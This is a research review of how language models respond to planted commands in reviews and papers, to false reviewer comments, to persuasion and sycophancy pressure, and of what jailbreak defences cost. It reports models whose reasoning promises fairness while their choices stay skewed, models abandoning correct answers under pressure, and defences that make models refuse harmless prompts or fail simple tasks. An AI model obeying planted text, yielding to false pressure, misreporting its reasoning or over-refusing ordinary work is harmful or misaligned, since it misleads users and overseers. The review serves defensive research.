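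One argument for the penalty is that it deters sellers from planting commands. That works only if the seller planted them, which the model usually can't check. In the refund case the author is known, but the penalty can still produce the wrong decision. If a customer's kettle leaked on arrival and he adds a line telling the system to approve his request, the shop should ignore that line and still refund him.

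### Warnings and criterion anchors

Paeng then tested whether changing the system prompt would restore the Edifier's share when the review contained only the commands. Two of the prompts had a criterion anchor, which told the model to base its choice on noise cancellation, battery life, audio codec, water resistance and price. The table shows how often the Edifier reached the top two, with 50 trials in each cell.

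| Condition | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 54% | 26% |
| Commands, no defence | 8% | 8% |
| General warning about spam and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| Warning about planted commands | 20% | 6% |
| Criterion anchor | 36% | 22% |
| Criterion anchor and warning about commands | 34% | 6% |
| Worked example of how to treat such documents | 0% | 2% |
| Free reasoning before the answer | 6% | 0% |
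| Reasoning with a verdict on each document | 4% | 0% |

On Opus, the anchor alone recovered 28 percentage points, leaving the Edifier 18 points below the baseline. The warning about commands alone recovered 12 points, leaving it 34 below. Together they recovered 26 points, leaving it 20 below, so the warning added nothing once the anchor was present.

The anchor may have been useful because it named the criteria. The general warning also included a request for a recommendation based on objective specifications, but it didn't list any and recovered only 4 points on Opus.

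The anchor was also the best defence on Sonnet, where it left the Edifier 4 points below the baseline. Adding the warning removed the benefit and cut the Edifier's share from 22% to 6%, possibly because the warning draws the model's attention to the commands and so triggers the penalty again. But that drop is from 11 trials to 3, which is weak evidence in an experiment with so many comparisons.

Chance could also explain some of the differences on Opus. The warning's 12-point gain is a difference of only six trials. The 18-point gap between the anchor and the baseline is nine trials, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the anchor worked perfectly.

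A more serious problem is that Paeng never tested the anchors and warnings with the original review. An instruction to compare specifications could help a well-specified but little-known product even when the review contains no planted commands. The published results therefore don't show how much of the commands' effect remained once the anchor was added. If the Edifier's share with the anchor and the original review were 70%, the commands would still be lowering it by 34 points, whereas if it were 36%, the anchor would have removed their effect completely.

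Reasoning before the answer didn't help. In the last condition in the table, Opus had to note whether each document contained planted commands, and it identified them in every trial. In 96% of trials, Opus wrote in its reasoning that it would ignore the commands and treat the Edifier fairly, but the Edifier reached the top two in only 4% of trials. In one trial, Opus wrote that the Edifier was a good product and that the planted text earned it neither a bonus nor a penalty, then recommended AirPods and Galaxy Buds.

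That ranking could be honest in a single trial, since the Edifier doesn't always reach the top two anyway. But when Opus reasoned about the original documents, the Edifier's share was 72%. The prompt for that test was somewhat different, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop from 72% to 4%. So a shop can't rely on a promise of fairness in the model's reasoning, just as it can't rely on a model's denial that a comment influenced it.

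Other studies have found similar problems with reasoning. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning corrects some sycophantic answers and conceals the bias in others. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), a Qwen model grading mathematics solutions tended to become more biased when it reasoned before scoring, because it often repeated the solution's persuasive language when justifying the score.

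A method similar to the anchor worked much better against a different kind of pressure. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants whose system prompt hinted that they should recommend a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on average across ten open models. The right rate for such an expensive flight is presumably close to zero, so the drop is unlikely to be an over-correction. With the Edifier, the right rate is somewhere in the middle, so a defence can leave the rate too high or push it too low.

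Paeng's study is a single-author workshop paper. Its 50 trials per cell repeat one question about the same documents in different orders, in one language and one product category. The effect on Opus is repeatable in this case (the 8% share has a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 19%), but the trials don't show how common it is. The evidence for anchors is even weaker, since it comes from two models and lacks the tests with the original review.

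### False reviewers in content moderation

When a model chooses between two labels, a defence can over-correct on one and fail on the other. In the preprint *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models label social media posts as hateful or normal, then decide again after reading a comment from an invented reviewer who chose the wrong label. The reviewer might argue that a hateful post was only a joke, or claim to see a coded insult in a normal one.

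The researchers tested three defences against their strongest comments, which gave both a distorted rule for what counts as hateful and a reason for the wrong label:

- The hedge places a second comment, which supports the correct label, before the false one. It is a form of balanced context.
- The "reconsider" prompt comes after the model has revised its label. It asks the model to check the label again and ignore any instructions inside the reviewer's comment.
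- The "judge independently" prompt also comes after the revision. It tells the model to set the reviewer's opinion aside and decide from the post and the definition of hateful content, which makes it similar to a criterion anchor.

The table shows the percentage of correct labels on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, one of the two datasets. Hateful and normal posts count equally in the average.

| | Qwen3-8B, hateful | Qwen3-8B, normal | Qwen3-8B, average | Gemma4-E4B, hateful | Gemma4-E4B, normal | Gemma4-E4B, average |
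|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the false comment | 85.2 | 66.6 | 75.9 | 65.0 | 91.5 | 78.3 |
| After it, no defence | 38.1 | 6.4 | 22.3 | 64.2 | 30.4 | 47.3 |
| Hedge | 99.8 | 7.6 | 53.7 | 98.7 | 24.2 | 61.5 |
| Reconsider | 35.4 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 64.8 | 35.1 | 50.0 |
| Judge independently | 41.6 | 47.0 | 44.3 | 64.8 | 34.3 | 49.6 |

The hedge had the highest average accuracy of any defence for both models, but on Qwen almost all of the improvement came from hateful posts. Accuracy on normal posts rose by only about one point. With the hedge, Qwen called about 96% of all posts hateful. A program that labelled every post hateful would score 50%, not far below the hedge's 53.7%.

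The hedge raised Gemma's average accuracy by 14 points, but the defence worked less well than that gain suggests. Accuracy on normal posts, which the attack had already reduced, fell further, from 30.4% to 24.2%. The average rose because accuracy on hateful posts, which the false comments had hardly affected, rose to 98.7%, far above its original level. The second dataset showed the same pattern on both models.

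Qwen behaved like a model that answers "hateful" whenever reviewers disagree, so its own bias determined nearly every answer. The order of the comments can't explain this. On both hateful and normal posts, the model read the argument for the correct label first and the argument for the wrong label last. A model that always followed the first reviewer would therefore get both kinds of post right, and one that always followed the last would get both wrong.

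The researchers also used the correct label to write the hedge, an advantage a real system wouldn't have. A platform would have to write the hedge to support the model's first label, which is sometimes wrong.

The two later prompts helped mainly with normal posts. "Judge independently" raised Qwen's accuracy from 6.4% to 47.0% on normal posts and from 38.1% to 41.6% on hateful ones. "Reconsider" raised accuracy less on normal posts and slightly lowered it on hateful ones. Neither prompt changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 5 points on either kind of post.

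Which defence looks best also depends on the mix of posts. Suppose 95% of the posts under review are normal and every post gets a false comment. At the rates in the table, Qwen would label about 12% of posts correctly with the hedge (0.05 × 99.8 + 0.95 × 7.6) and about 47% with "judge independently". The hedge scores higher in the experiment only because half of the posts in it are hateful.

Models differ in which error they make, so a platform can't solve this by always leaning towards "normal". On the same dataset, the false comments reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on hateful posts from 75.1% to 0.8%, so that model needs more help detecting hateful posts.

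Fine-tuning on examples of such exchanges worked much better than any of the prompts. The fine-tuned Qwen labelled 88.6% of hateful posts and 80.6% of normal posts correctly despite the false comments, close to its accuracy without them. Lu and colleagues found similar results for two other small models. However, they tested the fine-tuned models only with false comments, so these models may have learned to ignore all reviewers. That would be a loss, because correct comments had raised the accuracy of the original Qwen and Gemma models by 14.8 points on average.

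### How to test for over-correction

To detect over-correction, a test has to compare the defended decision with the one the model makes when there is no pressure. A common way to judge a defence is to compare only the results under attack, with and without it. By that standard, the hedge succeeded on Gemma, and any increase in the Edifier's share above 8% counts as progress, however large.

Let p₀ be how often the model chooses the option that the pressure favours when there is neither pressure nor a defence. Let d₀ be the rate with the defence alone, and d₁ the rate with both the defence and the pressure. Then

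d₁ − p₀ = (d₀ − p₀) + (d₁ − d₀)

If the left side is positive, the decision still shifts somewhat in the direction of the pressure. If it is negative, the decision has moved too far the other way. The first term on the right is the defence's effect on ordinary decisions, and the second is the pressure's remaining effect with the defence in place.

When Opus reasoned about the earbuds, p₀ was 54%, d₀ was 72% and d₁ was 4%. The reasoning added 18 points and the commands removed 68, for a total change of −50 points. For the criterion anchor, only the total change of −18 points is known, because nobody has measured d₀.

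Like the direction-flipped audit, the test should include pressure in both directions, and its measures must be able to detect a backfire. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, hid an instruction to write a positive review in 898 research papers and had 12 models review them. Among papers that had originally scored below 8 out of 10, they counted how many received a higher score, how many reached 8, and how many drew less criticism. GPT-5.4 raised its score for only 9.5% of these papers, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But a model that lowered scores in response to the hidden instruction would also have a low figure on this measure.

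Results should also be reported separately for each correct answer, as in the moderation table. Opposite errors can still cancel out within a group, so it helps to compare each decision with its own baseline. Christian and Mazor did this with 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the model's answer to the same case without the person's race or gender. For GPT-4.1, the average absolute difference in log-odds was 3.85. An instruction to ignore race and gender reduced some of the average differences between groups, but it increased the average absolute difference from baseline to 4.64. Asking the model to answer as if it didn't know the person's race or gender increased it to 9.24.

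Chat models can also over-correct by expressing uncertainty where they had answered correctly. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that an instruction against sycophancy made correct answers less likely to change to match a user's false belief, by up to 6.5 points in some settings. But of the correct answers that DeepSeek had given without reasoning despite the false belief, 21.8% became expressions of uncertainty, which a test that counts only wrong answers would not record.

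For refunds, the shop would need past requests that deserved approval and others that deserved refusal. It would run each request with no comment, with a comment favouring approval and with an equally strong comment favouring refusal. The comments should add no new facts. The shop would do all three runs both with and without the defence, then count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately.

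Such a test needs a lot of cases. Paeng calculates that reliably detecting a drop like the 14-point one for Galaxy Buds on Opus would take about 160 trials per condition, over three times as many as the experiment had.

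## Can a model resist false pressure and still accept corrections?

The shop test above can't show whether a defended model would still accept a valid correction from a customer. Studies that test for this as well have found that training a model only to resist pressure usually makes it reject valid corrections too. Training on both false pressure and valid corrections gives a better balance, but the benefit seems to depend on whether the model can judge the competing answers itself.

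### A test that argues both ways

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test called DuET-PD from 2,246 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 1,300 come from MMLU-Pro, which covers professional subjects such as law and physics, and 946 come from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, where exactly one option is safe. They kept half of the questions for training and tested on the rest, as follows:

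1. The model answers a question without any outside text.
2. If the answer is right, a simulated user argues for a plausible wrong option. If it is wrong, the user argues for the right one.
3. The user makes three appeals, one per turn. After each appeal, the researchers ask the original question again and record the answer. They leave this check out of the conversation, so the model doesn't see it later.

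They ran this separately for seven kinds of appeal: logic, evidence, experts, official bodies, hope, fear and repetition. Each message opened by claiming that the answer it supported was the correct one.

GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all the appeals, and some of their evidence looks invented. For one psychology question, the appeals for the right answer cite the same journal and professional association as the appeals for the wrong one. The wording is therefore little help in distinguishing a correction from a misleading appeal, so the model needs some prior knowledge of the answer.

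The harmful flip rate, g, is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after the third turn. Receptiveness, r, is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after the third turn. If the model's initial accuracy is a, its accuracy over all questions is a(1 − g) after misleading persuasion and a + (1 − a)r after corrective persuasion.

GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 55.85% to 27.32% after misleading persuasion, which means it kept 48.9% of its correct answers. Tan and colleagues write in one passage that it kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases, but that percentage is out of all questions, including those it got wrong from the start.

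### Results for nine models

| Model | MMLU-Pro: right at first | r | g | SALAD-Bench: right at first | r | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 85.3% | 51.1% | 85.2% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1% | 96.4% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 63.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 72.0% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.5% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 75.4% | 90.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7% | 97.6% | 89.7% | 69.9% | 65.8% | 75.1% |
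| Qwen2-7B | 40.0% | 85.0% | 67.8% | 54.5% | 32.8% | 44.1% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 31.5% | 94.5% | 83.1% | 71.8% | 47.8% | 66.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 24.2% | 88.0% | 73.3% | 54.7% | 28.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5% | 95.2% | 85.8% | 74.6% | 61.1% | 26.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.7% of corrections on MMLU-Pro, the highest rate of any model. But it also gave up 96.7% of its right answers, so it was agreeing almost regardless of whether the advice was good. The difference between these rates, r − g, is a better sign of whether a model can tell good advice from bad. The difference was 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 34 for GPT-4o. On the safety questions, it was negative for five of the seven open models, which means they gave up right answers more readily than they accepted corrections.

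GPT-4o seems stubborn on safety, accepting only 26.3% of corrections, but that figure covers just the 70 or so questions it first got wrong.

Repeating the claimed answer flipped 76.0% of the open models' correct answers on average, as many as any of the more elaborate appeals. For the two GPT models, repetition flipped 32.2% and appeals to evidence flipped 40.9%. A shop that screened comments for persuasive arguments would therefore miss much of the problem with models like these.

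All nine models date from 2023 or 2024. Tan and colleagues tested three pairs of older and newer models from the same family, and the newer model in each pair gave up right answers more often. In A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), Nancy Chen, one of the researchers, attributes this to developers optimising for helpfulness over truth and safety. Three pairs of small models are too few to establish a trend or its cause.

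### A balanced instruction

The balanced instruction in DuET-PD tells the model to be cautious and critical and to consider all the evidence. It tells the model to accept correct information without being swayed by information that may be wrong. The researchers added this instruction after the model's first answer and tested it only on Llama-3.1-8B.

The instruction made almost no difference on MMLU-Pro, where the harmful flip rate fell by 1.9 points and receptiveness by 0.1. It helped on both measures on SALAD-Bench, cutting the harmful flip rate by 13 points and raising receptiveness by 16, but the model still lost 81% of its right answers. The instruction covers what to do with correct information but not how to recognise it, which may be why it did so little on the harder questions.

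Instructions that only ask for resistance to pressure have mixed results on other models. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, then challenged every answer with just "are you sure?". The instruction did not measurably change how often the model abandoned right answers (7.9% to 7.3%) or corrected wrong ones (13.4% to 14.2%).

### Training on pairs of answers

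Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same conversation, with one marked as better. It makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, while discouraging large departures from the original model. In the refund case, the conversation might contain the argument that "thirty days" means working days. The better response would explain why the request is late, and the worse one would approve the refund.

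For DuET-PD, Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. Resist-only training used conversations in which the model was right and the user misled it. Holistic DPO added conversations in which the model was wrong and the better reply accepted the user's correction. Both methods also rewarded right answers given before any persuasion. GPT-4o-mini wrote the better replies in one set of training pairs, and a second set rewarded the right option when the researchers asked the question again.

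| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro: right at first | r | g | SALAD-Bench: right at first | r | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.4% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 72.0% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Balanced instruction | 37.4% | 98.6% | 94.8% | 72.0% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Resist-only, all data | 36.5% | 14.4% | 6.6% | 90.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Resist-only, a fifth of the data | 37.1% | 92.3% | 72.1% | 84.1% | 64.8% | 13.6% |
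| Holistic DPO, all data | 37.5% | 89.4% | 73.5% | 89.0% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

Resist-only training on its full dataset produced a model that almost never changed its answers to safety questions, whether the user was right or wrong. Holistic DPO cut the harmful flip rate on those questions from 94.2% to 14.0% and left receptiveness to correction almost unchanged.

The paper's main result is that accuracy under misleading safety appeals rose from 4.21% to 76.54%. About 15 of those 72 percentage points come from higher initial accuracy, and the rest from fewer flips. The model may partly have learned to prefer options that sound safe, which would help it reject a harmful suggestion and accept a safe one without weighing the user's arguments. That shortcut doesn't exist for physics or law, and on MMLU-Pro the model still lost 73.5% of its right answers after the same training.

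Resist-only training on a fifth of the data included no examples of accepting a correction, yet it did slightly better than the full Holistic DPO on both MMLU-Pro rates and only slightly worse overall on SALAD-Bench. This raises doubt about what produced the balance, though these look like single training runs, so small differences may be noise. Holistic DPO has a clearer advantage in how well it tolerates more training. Its receptiveness on SALAD-Bench stayed at 70% or more with every amount of data, whereas resist-only training reduced receptiveness to 10.4% with two fifths of the data.

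### Persuasion-balanced training

Tan and colleagues built on *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024). That paper's method, persuasion-balanced training, takes its examples from debates between two small models about trivia questions. At each turn, a model writes several replies, for example a stubborn one and an agreeable one, and the debate continues separately from each. A reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus the points of all the replies that follow from it. A reply can therefore score well by steering the debate towards the right answer, even if it doesn't state that answer.

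The researchers then paired alternative replies that gave different answers and marked the higher-scoring one as better. In most pairs the better reply resisted pressure, so the researchers discarded some of these to balance them with pairs where the better reply accepted a correction. They trained three models, each three times. In each run, the model first learned to imitate the better replies and was then trained with DPO.

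The table shows how often each model ended up with the right answer when the other speaker was wrong (kept) and when the other speaker was right (corrected).

| Training | Mistral-7B, kept | Corrected | Llama-3.1-8B, kept | Corrected | Llama-3.1-70B, kept | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
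| Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Balanced training improved both resistance to false pressure and receptiveness to corrections in the two Llama models. In Mistral-7B, resistance roughly doubled but receptiveness fell by 6 points. Resist-only training slightly reduced resistance in the 70-billion-parameter model, probably because the model learned to refuse questions in some of the training runs. In another test, this resist-only model's accuracy before its answers were questioned was only 43.9%, compared with 73.1% for the untrained model. A score based only on the drop in accuracy after questioning would have made the training look successful, because the drop was just 0.4 points.

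To find out how a trained Llama-3.1-8B decided whether to switch answers, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues predicted its decisions from several signals. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict about 96% of the decisions correctly. How confident either speaker sounded added little.

The training seems to teach a model to compare the two answers and keep the one it finds more plausible. That works for trivia, where plausible answers are often correct. It would also explain why Holistic DPO helped less on MMLU-Pro, where Llama-3.1-8B knew fewer of the answers. But a model can't tell from its training whether a particular customer's kettle leaked, so it needs a record it can check.

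A small model may give in to false pressure even when the original source is in its input. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a study of how models use stored information, restored the original source to the model's input and then pushed a false claim for four turns, with a fabricated source to support it. Strong models resisted in 90% to 100% of trials, while an 8-billion-parameter model resisted in 0% to 27%.

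### Later tests

No one seems to have published a rerun of DuET-PD on models from 2026. The closest to a replication is a medical test by Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, which also used Llama-3.1-8B. They compared their own method, which teaches a model to keep correct diagnoses under pressure, with training based on DuET-PD and with persuasion-balanced training.

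| Training | Right diagnoses kept after three turns | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | not reported |
| DuET-PD | 11.2% | 98.0% |
| Persuasion-balanced | 61.4% | 78.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues' method | 99.8% | 59.7% |

DuET-PD training transferred poorly, preserving only 11.2% of correct diagnoses. Xiao and colleagues don't say which version they used, though the high rate of accepted corrections suggests it was Holistic DPO. Their own method had an advantage because they drew its training questions from the same medical benchmarks as the test questions. Even so, it rejected about two in five valid corrections.

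In these tests, a correction and a false claim can look alike. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used an unsupported claim as pressure and a reference note as evidence to make the difference clearer. They trained four small open models with DPO on four datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, training only on pressure examples reduced harmful flips by 32.9 points, but it also reduced corrections from a reference note by 53.7 points. Training on both kinds of example reduced harmful flips by 26.4 points and slightly increased corrections.

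But this joint training failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Three of the seven involved Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure best before training. Training it only to resist pressure made it give up right answers more often on all four datasets. A method that helps weak models may therefore harm models that already resist pressure well, which could include newer ones.

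*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested current models on MMLU-Pro questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the answer suggested by a user in 21% of cases and the answer suggested by a source described as reliable in 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5 the rates were 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong, so these rates can't be used as estimates of r and g. But they suggest that a model can look resistant to users mainly because it rarely changes its answers for anyone.

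Prompts against sycophancy also made models less likely to accept both false claims and correct ones. Models followed a user's false claim about as often when only an independent grader would see the answer as when the user would see it, so a tendency to please the user doesn't explain much of the effect. Shapira and colleagues argue instead that models give a user's claim too much weight as evidence. If so, it will be hard to make models less responsive to false claims without also making them less responsive to correct ones.

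Two studies found conditions in which the rates at which models correct wrong answers and abandon right ones change by different amounts. Lee varied how much Qwen3-4B could write after a bare challenge to its answer. With at most 96 tokens (pieces of words), it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, so the challenge raised its overall accuracy by 5.7 points. Typed decision models, which write nothing before they answer, may therefore correct fewer of their mistakes, but Lee didn't test any.

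*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model quotes the parts of its input that look like pressure and the parts that look like relevant information. Software then reduces the weight of the pressure and increases the weight of the information inside the model. In tests where a user and a supplied document supported different answers, Qwen3.5-9B followed the document in 58.2% of cases with the method, up from 44.0% without it, and followed the user in 5.5%, down from 22.5%.

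However, He and colleagues made the document support a false answer and counted following it as correct. The method would presumably also make the model more likely to follow a document that an attacker had planted. They tested only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so the results don't measure its receptiveness to correction.

### When a defence pays

If a defence lowers both g and r, whether to use it depends on how often the model meets each kind of message. Let m be the share of initially right answers that come under misleading pressure, and c the share of initially wrong answers that receive a valid correction. Final accuracy is then

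a(1 − mg) + (1 − a)cr

The first term counts right answers that survive, and the second counts wrong answers that get corrected.

In an example with invented numbers, the shop handles 1,000 refund requests and the model initially gets 800 right (a = 0.8). Misleading comments accompany 80 of those 800 (m = 0.1), and valid corrections accompany 100 of the 200 it got wrong (c = 0.5).

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
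|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip rate, g | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Receptiveness, r | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Right decisions lost | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 90 | 50 |
| Final accuracy | 85.0% | 83.4% |

The defence saves 24 right decisions but gives up 40 corrections, so accuracy falls by 1.6 points. It pays only if the first number is larger than the second. In general, if it lowers g by Δg and r by Δr, it pays when

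m > (1 − a)cΔr / (aΔg)

Here the threshold is (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.3), or about 17%. To exceed it, the shop would need misleading comments on more than 133 of the 800 decisions the model got right.

Lee derived a related rule for the case in which every answer gets the same challenge (m = c = 1). Challenging the model then raises accuracy only if its initial accuracy, a, is below r/(r + g), because a model that starts with more right answers can lose more of them when challenged.

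The next table uses the formula to compare the versions of Llama-3.1-8B in DuET-PD, based on each version's own initial accuracy. It assumes that half of the right answers come under misleading pressure and half of the wrong ones receive a correction.

| Version | Final accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Final accuracy, SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.2% | 48.1% |
| Balanced instruction | 50.5% | 55.1% |
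| Resist-only, all data | 39.8% | 89.8% |
| Holistic DPO, all data | 51.7% | 86.6% |

On MMLU-Pro, Holistic DPO gains only 1.5 points, and resist-only training loses more than 10. On SALAD-Bench, resist-only training scores slightly higher than Holistic DPO, although Tan and colleagues call it impractical because it rejects nearly all corrections. The resist-only model's first answers are right 90% of the time, so it has few mistakes to correct. The ranking would change if corrections were common and misleading pressure were rare.

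The 17% threshold assumes that the defence doesn't change initial accuracy, but DPO clearly changed it on SALAD-Bench. The formula assumes that only misleading messages follow right answers and only valid corrections follow wrong ones, but a customer whom the model wrongly refused might also argue badly. It treats m and g as fixed, although attackers who adapt to a defence could raise both. It also counts every error equally. If losing a right decision harmed the shop twice as much as missing a correction, the threshold would halve to about 8%.

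A single value of c would be misleading for refunds. Customers complain when a shop wrongly refuses them, but few report that it wrongly paid them, so c is probably close to zero for wrong approvals. The shop would therefore have to estimate c separately for wrong refusals and wrong approvals, by having staff review a random sample of past decisions.

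## What do defences cost in refusals, accuracy and finished tasks?

The shop could review past decisions to learn how often its model was wrong, but some side effects of a defence don't appear as wrong decisions. The model might decline to answer, return something the software can't use, or take five times as long. Researchers have measured these side effects mainly for defences against planted commands and harmful requests. Some of those defences had very small side effects, while others made models refuse ordinary questions or fail at simple tasks, and the same defence could barely affect one model but severely impair another. There is much less evidence about the side effects of defences against one-sided argument.

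### How researchers measure each cost

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023), a common test for over-refusal, from 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 harmful prompts. One of the harmless prompts is a question about how to blow up a balloon. They concluded that models refuse harmless prompts because they react too strongly to certain words. They also found that a system prompt can't reliably make a model safe without making it refuse too much.

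A model can fail to help without clearly refusing. One version of Llama 2 called the balloon question "not meaningful" and didn't answer it. A program that searches for phrases like "I can't help" would miss this. Language models used to judge responses also make mistakes. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) used a language model and a phrase-matching program to label 8,559 responses, then checked 1,413 of the doubtful ones by hand. They overruled the language model in about a quarter of those, often because the response began with a refusal but then gave usable help.

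Clean accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly with the defence on and no attack. If the questions come without comments, as in the test of warnings on Jev, clean accuracy doesn't measure whether the defence makes the model lose the benefit of useful comments. An average over many subjects can also hide a sharp drop in accuracy on one of them.

For agents, researchers measure task completion, the share of multi-step tasks that the agent finishes correctly within a set limit. Small refusal rates matter more in these tasks because they add up over many steps. If an agent has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing at each step, and every refusal ends the task, it gets through ten steps only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A completion rate doesn't show why the agent failed or whether it did something harmful along the way.

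Inference cost is the extra computing a defence needs, measured in queries, tokens, time or energy. Researchers usually report it per response, which understates the total for a defence that makes the agent fail and retry.

### Three costs in one benchmark

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured over-refusal, accuracy and inference cost together. Their July preprint covers 11 defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, on six small open models. The defences include the following:

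- A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable.
- LlamaGuard is a second model that checks the answer.
- Self-Defend checks the request for harmful intent before the model answers.
- Intention Analysis makes the model work out what the user wants first.
- SmoothLLM runs several altered copies of the prompt.

The table shows results for Mistral-7B. The ordinary requests come from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations, and the maths and health questions come from standard model benchmarks. The refusal figures include only complete refusals.

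| Defence | Harmful requests accepted | Ordinary requests refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Maths correct | Health questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 55% | 42% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 43.3% | 11.6% | 55% | 42% |
| LlamaGuard | 25.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 55% | 14% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 80.8% | 1% | 10% |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 1% | 24% |
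| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 44% | 41% |

The perplexity filter left accuracy unchanged but refused between 42.9% and 44.9% of ordinary requests on all six models. The rate varied little between models, presumably because the filter acts on the text before the model sees it. It might have blocked so many requests because real messages, unlike cleanly written exam questions, contain typos and odd formatting. This refusal rate makes it hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' view that such filters are the safest default for general assistants because they preserve accuracy and need little computing.

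The perplexity filter lowered acceptance of XSTest's harmful requests by at most 3.5 points on any model, while raising refusals of its harmless prompts by 10 to 14 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the filter, because XSTest's harmful requests are in plain English and the filter is meant to catch attacks containing strings of gibberish.

LlamaGuard hardly changed refusals or maths accuracy, but accuracy on health questions fell from 42% to 14%. Those questions have up to ten options, so guessing gets roughly 10% right. Accuracy this low suggests the defence often kept the model from giving a usable answer. A study that measured only refusals and maths would have missed the drop.

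Self-Defend let through almost no harmful requests on Mistral, but a model that refused everything would let through none. Its side effects were much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B. Acceptance of harmful requests fell from 7.5% to 1.5%, while refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 4.8% to 17.2%. Maths accuracy didn't change, but accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 14%.

SmoothLLM used the most computation, increasing response time and energy use by more than 400% on Llama-3.1-8B.

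Zhang and colleagues also counted partial refusals, which would include some hedged answers. These figures are unreliable because complete and partial refusals by Qwen2-7B with Self-Defend add up to 106% of the XSTest prompts.

### Reacting to position and to single words

Training a model to resist planted commands can make it mistake harmless text for an attack when the two look similar. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested this with two training methods. StruQ separates instructions from other text with special delimiters and trains the model to follow only those instructions. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies, one of which resists a planted command.

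In the January study, the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and scored each answer separately. The table shows results on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects.

| Model and defence | First question refused | Second question refused | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, none | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
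| Mistral, none | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

The paper is unclear about whether the undefended models saw the questions in pairs or one at a time. Comparing the first and second questions within a defended model avoids this problem, and the gap between them still reaches 88 points.

The refusals are partly reasonable, because a planted command can also look like a second request further down the prompt. The model should ignore an extra question that came from a retrieved document, but it should answer both questions when the user asked them.

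Li and colleagues also report that the defended models do worse on unfamiliar topics. However, five of the six accuracy averages behind this claim match those from the two-question prompts, so the drop could come from the question's position. On the first question, where position shouldn't matter, Llama-3's MMLU accuracy still fell, but by much less, from 68% to 60% with StruQ and to 55% with SecAlign.

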